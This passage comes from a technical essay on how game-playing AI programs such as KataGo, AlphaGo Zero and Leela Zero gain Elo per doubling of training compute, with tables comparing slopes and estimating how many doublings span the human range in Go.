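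Reaching a superhuman rating without search would take much more training compute. The raw network that Wang and colleagues studied was about 1,100 Elo below the best human of 2022. At the public run's 95 to 180 Elo per doubling of compute, closing that gap would take another 6 to 12 doublings, unless better network designs made up some of the difference.

### Equal visits, equal time and equal arithmetic

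Braun compared a chess network in three ways with a compact version that had 13 times fewer parameters:

| Basis of comparison | Visits, compact against full | Compact network's deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 64 against 64 | 291 Elo |
| Equal time | 186 against 64 | 166 Elo |
| Equal arithmetic | 850 against 64 | none measurable |

Each evaluation by the compact network took a thirteenth of the arithmetic, but the network made only about three times as many visits in the same time. Part of the time goes on managing the search tree and moving data, and a smaller network does not shorten that work. Comparing networks by arithmetic alone therefore overstates how well smaller networks play on a given machine.

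The same choice changes the measured Elo gain per doubling over a long training run. Between day 0.75 and day 157, g170 gained 3,103 Elo at equal visits over about 11.5 doublings of training compute, or 270 per doubling. Its last network used 48 times as much arithmetic per visit as its first. Giving the first network 48 times as many visits, or 5.6 doublings of search, would add 840 to 1,390 Elo at the project's 150 to 250 per doubling.

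Correcting for the extra evaluations a smaller network can run with the same arithmetic leaves a gain of 150 to 200 Elo per doubling of training compute. In self-play, however, the small network ran only about five times as many evaluations per hour as the largest one, so the correction at equal time is smaller and the gain is about 220 to 240 Elo. Both estimates, like the uncorrected one, include the late jump from a learning rate cut that the first network had not had.

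KataGo's public rating graph compares networks at equal visits because volunteers' hardware varies too much for fair timing. The site also offers a graph adjusted for equal time, with a warning that it may be inaccurate on other machines. The adjustment can change which network looks best. In January 2023 the developers described a new 18-block network as about as strong as the 60-block ones but faster, so it would roughly match them at equal visits and beat them at equal time. The larger 28-block network of 2024 ran more slowly, but in early tests it appeared stronger than the 18-block networks even at equal time.

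## How many doublings span the human range, and whether the gain per doubling is constant

Measured slopes for self-play programs run from a few dozen Elo per doubling of training compute to more than 1,000. Much of that spread comes from how researchers measured the gain, not from the games. The table below lists the slopes of each curve in order of increasing compute. The figures for Hex, Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and the two video games are conversions of published fits. The rest are calculations from ratings and compute estimates.

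| Game or program | Kind of curve | Ratings tied to | Search per move | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, up to 9 × 9 | frontier | perfect play | 64 visits | 154, then flat at perfect play |
| Connect Four, Pentago | frontier | perfect or near-perfect play | 300 visits | 66, then flat near perfect play |
| Oware | frontier | other Oware programs | 300 visits | 45 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | one run, fixed network | older programs, human matches | 1,600 visits | 860–1,300, then 760–1,000 |
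| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | end of one run | AlphaGo Master | 5 seconds or more | 350–390 |
| AlphaGo Zero, both runs | two finished networks | older programs, human matches | mostly 0.4 seconds | 140–190 |
| AlphaZero, Go | ends of two runs | AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero | timed | 400 (earlier run), 260 (later run) |
| AlphaZero, shogi | end of one run | Elmo | timed | 152 |
| AlphaZero, chess | end of one run | Stockfish | timed | 43–82 |
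| ELF OpenGo | end of one run | its own prototype | – | 120–410 |
| Leela Zero | one run, growing network | KataGo and ELF | equal visits | 673, 625, 582, 262 |
| KataGo, 2019 | one run, growing network | mainly KataGo | 1,200 visits | 282, 212, 313 |
| KataGo, 2019 | one run, growing network | Leela Zero and ELF | 1,600 visits | 179, 138, 218 |
| KataGo, g170 | one run, growing network | mainly KataGo | 1,200 visits | 365, 244, 267, 192, 204, 492 |
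| KataGo, 2019 and g170 | two finished 20-block networks | mainly KataGo | 1,200 visits | 155–171 |
| KataGo, public run | two networks | KataGo | mixed | 95–180 |
| Chess on eight graphics cards, 2026 | end of one run | Stockfish 13 | 64 visits | 26, give or take 170 |
| Starpilot, Craftax, 2026 | frontier | random play | none | 73, 67 |

Measured compute frontiers in board games rise by 45 to 154 Elo per doubling. Slopes within a single Go run are mostly higher, because a run that starts below the frontier gains extra Elo by catching up. Go has no measured frontier. The nearest substitute is to compare finished networks from separate runs, which gives 140 to 190 Elo per doubling for AlphaGo Zero and 155 to 171 for KataGo.

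### Why the count can't start at zero compute

No number of doublings gets from zero to a positive amount, so any count needs a starting point above zero. The choice makes an enormous difference to the average slope. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run climbed between 7,500 and 8,500 Elo from random play, and the same climb gives these averages:

| Start of the count | Doublings to the end of the run | Average Elo per doubling |
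|---|---|---|
| First network evaluation | 40 | 185–210 |
| First finished game | 22 | 340–380 |
| First saved checkpoint | 9.5 | 790–900 |

Before takeoff the rating is flat, so starting the count at half as much compute adds a doubling but no Elo. Takeoff is therefore a better starting point, but where it appears depends on the number of games played. A match of 100 games can reliably detect a lead of about 70 Elo over a random player, while 1,024 games, the number Jones used for each pair in Hex, can detect about 22. With the shorter match, takeoff would appear at a higher level of compute on the same curve.

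For Go, the published records give only the earliest compute at which takeoff could have happened. AlphaGo Zero's first checkpoint was saved after 1,000 of 700,000 training steps, by which time it had used about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. According to Wu, KataGo's training data began with a window of 250,000 positions, which its smallest network needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations to generate. KataGo could therefore have taken off almost eight doublings before AlphaGo Zero had a trained network. By the time KataGo had used 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, it was probably at least as strong as an amateur 1 dan.

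### Doublings between human levels

KataGo's g170 run is the best source for counting the doublings, because its network grew along with its compute and so probably stayed closer to the frontier than AlphaGo Zero's fixed network. Wang and colleagues estimate that a network at the level of the 2019 run, which the project rates at 908, would rate 3,561 on goratings.org. The difference is 2,653, so subtracting that from a human rating gives the matching rating on the project's scale. The compute at each level can then be interpolated from KataGo's published ratings.

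Self-play inflates rating gaps, which affects this conversion. The gaps between KataGo networks shrink by about a third when the opponents are Leela Zero and ELF. To account for this, a second conversion multiplies every human gap by 1.5 on KataGo's scale and reduces the gain from search used to link that scale to human ratings.

| Level | Human Elo | g170 rating | Operations | g170 rating, allowing for inflation | Operations |
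|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur 1 dan | 1,840 | −813 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | −2,091 | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| New professional | 2,680 | 27 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | −831 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best human of 2022 | 3,845 | 1,192 | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 917 | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| End of g170 | – | 1,919 | 5.0 × 10²² | 1,919 | 5.0 × 10²² |

The 3 × 10¹⁸ figure is an extrapolation, since the project's first printed rating is −1,184. All the totals are somewhat too high because KataGo reuses stored evaluations, but this hardly affects the ratios between them.

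The next table gives the number of doublings between levels. The AlphaGo Zero column assumes a straight line from 3 hours, when it played like a beginner, to 36 hours, when it matched AlphaGo Lee's strength. The last column divides the Elo gaps by 140 to 190 Elo per doubling, which assumes that the slope between AlphaGo Zero's two finished networks applies at every level. The ranges cover both the older and newer European rank formulas.

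| Interval | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | KataGo g170 | At 140–190 Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff to amateur 1 dan | at most 6–7 | at most 3–8 | – |
| Amateur 1 dan to new professional | 1 | 3–5 | 4–9 |
| New professional to best human | 1–1.4 | 5–6 | 6–8 |
| Best human to end of run | 0.8 | 3–4 | – |
| Amateur 1 dan to best human | 2–2.4 | 8–11 | 11–17 |

AlphaGo Zero went from amateur 1 dan to the level of the best human with only about five times as much compute, but this ratio is weak evidence about the difficulty of Go. Because it used a 20-block network from the first game, it took far more compute than necessary to reach 1 dan, then passed the remaining levels within a few doublings. Leela Zero similarly went from strong club player to superhuman in 2.9 doublings, by Wu's rough labels.

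The KataGo count of 8 to 11 doublings, or a factor of roughly 200 to 2,500, is more useful. It uses ratings at 1,200 visits per move, and it would be higher if playing compute had stayed fixed while the network grew. Wu calls KataGo superhuman at the end of the 15-block stage, and using that point as the top of the human range would lower the count to about 7, not including the allowance for inflation.

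Wu also says that several people have trained KataGo from scratch to strong or top amateur strength in days on a single GPU. This supports the second conversion's earlier dates for amateur levels. The first conversion implies about 60 GPU-days to reach amateur 6 dan, and the second about 22. Even 22 may be too many, though the GPUs and settings could have differed.

AlphaGo's ranks offer a rough check on the professional part of the range. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, places the version that beat Fan Hui at professional 5 dan and the version that beat Lee Sedol at 9 dan. DeepMind rated them 595 points apart, or about 150 per professional dan. At that rate, the eight steps from 1 dan to 9 dan would span 1,190 points, compared with 1,165 in the table of human levels. The check isn't independent, because at least the first of the textbook's two ranks comes from AlphaGo's rating chart.

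Including beginners lengthens the range by an uncertain amount. On the assumed straight line, AlphaGo Zero took between 1.4 and 1.8 doublings to go from 20 kyu to amateur 1 dan. KataGo had almost certainly passed that stage before its first reported rating.

The largest runs continued well beyond human level. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used 4.5 doublings more compute in total than the shorter run had used when it passed the best human. KataGo's public run has added at least three doublings since the end of g170, even if we assume that every game used as much compute as one played by a 40-block network.

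### How straight the curves are

In small games, the frontiers are close to straight until programs approach perfect play. Jones's fit to the smaller Hex boards predicted performance on the larger ones, and Neumann and Gros found a straight line in both Connect Four and Pentago. Extending a straight line far beyond the data can still be misleading, as it was in Starpilot and Craftax, where it overestimated ratings.

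The rating curve for KataGo's g170 run is also nearly straight after the first two days. Between days 1.75 and 117, compute grew 390-fold, or 8.6 doublings, and the rating rose by 1,967 points, an average of 229 Elo per doubling. A straight line between the two end points differs from the three ratings in between by at most 113 points, about 6 per cent of the total gain.

All three ratings lie above the line, so the slope fell somewhat. It averaged 252 up to day 15.5 and 198 from then until day 117. Reducing the overall figure of 229 by a third for inflation gives about 150, almost the same as in Hex. The match may be a coincidence, especially since the slopes for Connect Four and Pentago are less than half as steep.

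AlphaGo Zero's slopes fell much more, from at least 760 Elo per doubling in the three-day run to between 350 and 390 at the end of the 40-day run. Leela Zero's fell from 673 to 262. These runs began further below the frontier than KataGo did, so they had a larger gap to close. The slope along the frontier can be constant even if each run starts steep and ends shallow.

The choice of unit also affects whether a curve looks straight. Hilton and colleagues had observed that compute frontiers in single-player games are not always smooth when performance is measured by average game score. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* therefore used simulated two-player matches and Elo.

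### What bends the Go curves

A network of fixed size gradually runs out of room to improve. KataGo provides unusually direct evidence, because the project trained 20-block and 40-block networks on the same games. The following slopes are calculated from the printed ratings, using the total compute of the run:

| Days of g170 | 20-block network | 40-block network |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 to 38.5 | 193 Elo per doubling | – |
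| 47 to 78 | 126 | 170 |
| 78 to 117 | 110 | 198 |

The smaller, 20-block network's improvement slowed while the larger network's did not, so there was still more to learn about Go at that level, and the smaller network was learning less of it. The same effect probably explains part of the long, nearly flat tail in AlphaGo Zero's curve, although DeepMind did not train a larger network on the same games for comparison.

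Switching to a larger network can also bend the curve up or down. The larger network does more arithmetic per visit, so part of its rating gain comes from extra compute during play. If the switch comes too early, strength can fall. In an earlier version of Braun's chess project, a rule based on training loss triggered a switch to a larger network that was about 270 Elo weaker than the one it replaced. Extra training on the same stored games had lowered the new network's loss without making it the better player. Braun's final method required the larger network to be competitive in two consecutive matches before it replaced the smaller one.

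The two g170 networks trained on the same games, so differences in training data can't explain why their slopes diverged. The 40-block network's extra computation per visit can't explain it either, because that advantage should stay about the same over time.

Cutting the learning rate adds Elo that earlier training had already made possible. In the last 11.5 days of g170, these cuts raised the 40-block network by 229 points, a 30-block network by 260 and the 20-block network by 106. The comparison is uneven because the learning rate fell sevenfold in total for the two larger networks but only fourfold for the 20-block one. Still, the gains show that an Elo curve measured at a high learning rate can understate what a network has learned, and by different amounts for different networks.

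This makes it hard to tell whether a network has reached its capacity or its learning rate is too high, because either can make the curve level off while training continues. The 40-block network appeared to have plateaued just before these learning-rate cuts. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had both of its cuts in the second half, when its fixed-size network may also have been improving more slowly, so we can't separate the two effects from that curve alone.

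Rating inflation makes slopes too high, but it seems to explain little of the bend in KataGo's curve. When Leela Zero and ELF replaced KataGo networks as the main opponents, the three slopes of the 2019 run fell by 37, 35 and 30 per cent. These reductions are nearly equal, so the shape of the curve is almost unchanged. In Leela Zero's official graph, however, inflation was severe enough to hide most of the slowdown that appeared against outside opponents.

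Each further gain could also be harder to learn. In Go, the evidence for this is much clearer in ranks than in Elo. On the newer European formula, KataGo climbed the six ranks from amateur 1 dan to new professional in 3 to 5 doublings, a range that covers both conversions and both rank formulas. It needed another 5 or 6 doublings to climb the 3.7 ranks from there to the best human. The gain therefore fell from between one and two ranks per doubling to about two-thirds of a rank. The Elo gain per doubling fell far less, so much of the fall in ranks reflects the changing value of a handicap stone.

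Elo in Go could eventually level off at a distant ceiling, as it does in Hex. The best human of 2022 was only a little over two ranks below the estimated level of perfect play, although the remaining room in Elo could be much larger or even unlimited. The measured slopes in Go don't show whether a program is nearing a ceiling or further improvements are just becoming harder to find, because both would produce the same slowdown.

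Separating most of these causes would require a set of runs like those in the small games, with several network sizes, a learning-rate schedule planned for each compute budget, and the same outside opponents throughout. Even then, the slope might not be constant in every game, since Neumann and Gros found a decline among larger Oware and Checkers networks.

### Whether a better method shifts the curve or changes its slope

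A more efficient training method can reduce the compute needed for every rating by the same factor, which leaves the number of doublings between an amateur and a champion unchanged. If the method instead helps more as compute grows, each doubling adds more Elo and fewer doublings separate the two.

KataGo needed less compute than Leela Zero to reach the same strength, but its advantage shrank as the networks improved. It matched LZ80, a Leela Zero network roughly at the level of a strong club player, with about an eightieth of the compute (6.3 doublings less). Its final 2019 network used about a tenth as much as Leela Zero at the same strength (3.3 doublings less). Going from LZ80 to that final level took Leela Zero about 4 doublings and KataGo about 7.

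Leela Zero's early bugs, its later use of ELF games and the comparison of its 40-block networks at equal visits all narrow the gap between it and KataGo as training proceeds. So does KataGo's use of small networks at first, which saved the most compute early on. KataGo's shallower curve therefore doesn't mean that its techniques lost their value.

Wu's tests with one technique removed suggest the opposite. Global pooling, forced visits and predicting the opponent's reply made little difference early in training and more later. Suppose, for example, that the versions with and without global pooling were equally strong after 0.5 billion network evaluations. From there, the full program took 1.6 doublings to reach 1,153 Elo and the version without pooling took 2.3, so removing pooling would have cut the gain per doubling by about 30 per cent. The tests lasted only two days, so they don't show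 whether the difference would have kept growing.

The 2019 run and g170 offer a closer comparison, because they used the same sequence of network sizes up to 20 blocks and have ratings in one pool. Interpolating between g170's ratings shows how much compute it needed to match each network from 2019:

| Rating of the 2019 network | Compute g170 needed, relative to 2019 |
|---|---|
| −1,146 | 120% |
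| −476 | 88% |
| 327 | 50% |
| 908 | 66% |

The newer methods saved no compute at first, but by the third comparison they saved half. The saving at the third comparison is probably an underestimate, because the learning rate had already been cut in the 2019 run but not in g170. The search limits also changed at different stages in the two runs, which explains some of the difference at 327. These results suggest that KataGo's improvements changed the slope of the curve early on and then acted more like a sideways shift of the curve.

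Work on other AI systems has also found changes in slope. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that much of the progress in algorithms depended on scale and raised the exponent of the scaling law. Switching to a method with a higher exponent is equivalent to multiplying compute by a larger factor in a big run than in a small one.

Two recent game projects made training much more efficient, but their published figures don't give the Elo gained per doubling of compute. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of each other's pieces. Its training run took a week on 16 GPUs and used about a five-hundredth of the compute of an earlier program that had not reached the level of top humans. It also needed about a thirtieth of the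 self-play games and a hundredth of the training examples. The researchers measured the network's Elo against a fixed opponent, which helps avoid the rating inflation that self-play can cause, but they published the curve only as a graph.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, the AI researcher Eric Jang says training a strong Go program from scratch costs a few thousand dollars in rented compute, compared with the millions DeepMind spent. The lower cost could come from cheaper hardware, or from a sideways shift or steeper slope in the curve of Elo against compute. The end point of a run isn't enough to tell which.

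### One handicap stone per doubling of network size

One informal estimate of the human range in Go uses network size instead of Elo. Its assumptions are that doubling the size of a network near AlphaZero's strength is worth about one handicap stone, and that a typical person could reach a few amateur dan with practice. The second assumption leaves about ten stones between an unusually weak trained player and the best human. The human range would then span about ten doublings, or a roughly 1,000-fold increase in network size.

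Converting this to training compute requires a rule for how the best network size grows with the budget. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that the best size is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.62. Ten doublings of size therefore correspond to

10 / 0.62 ≈ 16 doublings of training compute

or a factor of about 70,000. Pentago's exponent of 0.63 gives almost the same result.

This conversion is weak because the exponent comes from simple networks on boards of 36 and 42 cells, while Go programs use a different kind of network on a board of 361 points. Oware's exponent of 0.49 would give 20 doublings. If a larger Go network needed no additional positions, compute would grow only in proportion to network size, which would give 10 doublings. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also used networks much smaller than the Connect Four rule recommends, so doubling their size may have added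 more Elo than it would on the frontier.

The ten-stone range agrees well with the levels used for KataGo. By the newer European formula, the best human of 2022 is 9.7 ranks above an amateur 1 dan. KataGo covered that distance in about 8 to 11 doublings of compute rather than 16. Most of the difference comes from applying AlphaZero's gain per stone to much weaker players.

The estimate of one stone per doubling of network size equals 0.62 stones per doubling of compute. KataGo gained about the same between new professional and best human, at 0.6 to 0.8 ranks per doubling. At lower levels it gained one to two ranks per doubling, so it climbed the six ranks from amateur 1 dan to new professional in 3 to 5 doublings, compared with 10 at the estimated rate. Applying the estimate only to the 3.7 ranks from new professional to best human gives 6 doublings, and KataGo's 3 to 5 for the lower ranks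 bring the total to 9 to 11.

The estimate also fits the measured Elo slope among strong programs. At Labelle's figure of 302 Elo per stone for professionals, 0.62 stones per doubling of compute is 187 Elo, near the top of the range of 140 to 190 Elo per doubling between AlphaGo Zero's two finished networks. A stone is probably worth more than 302 Elo at AlphaZero's level, which would raise the result. In Connect Four, doubling the size of a fully trained network adds only about 105 Elo, so the conversion combines a growth rule from Connect Four with a much larger gain per doubling from Go.
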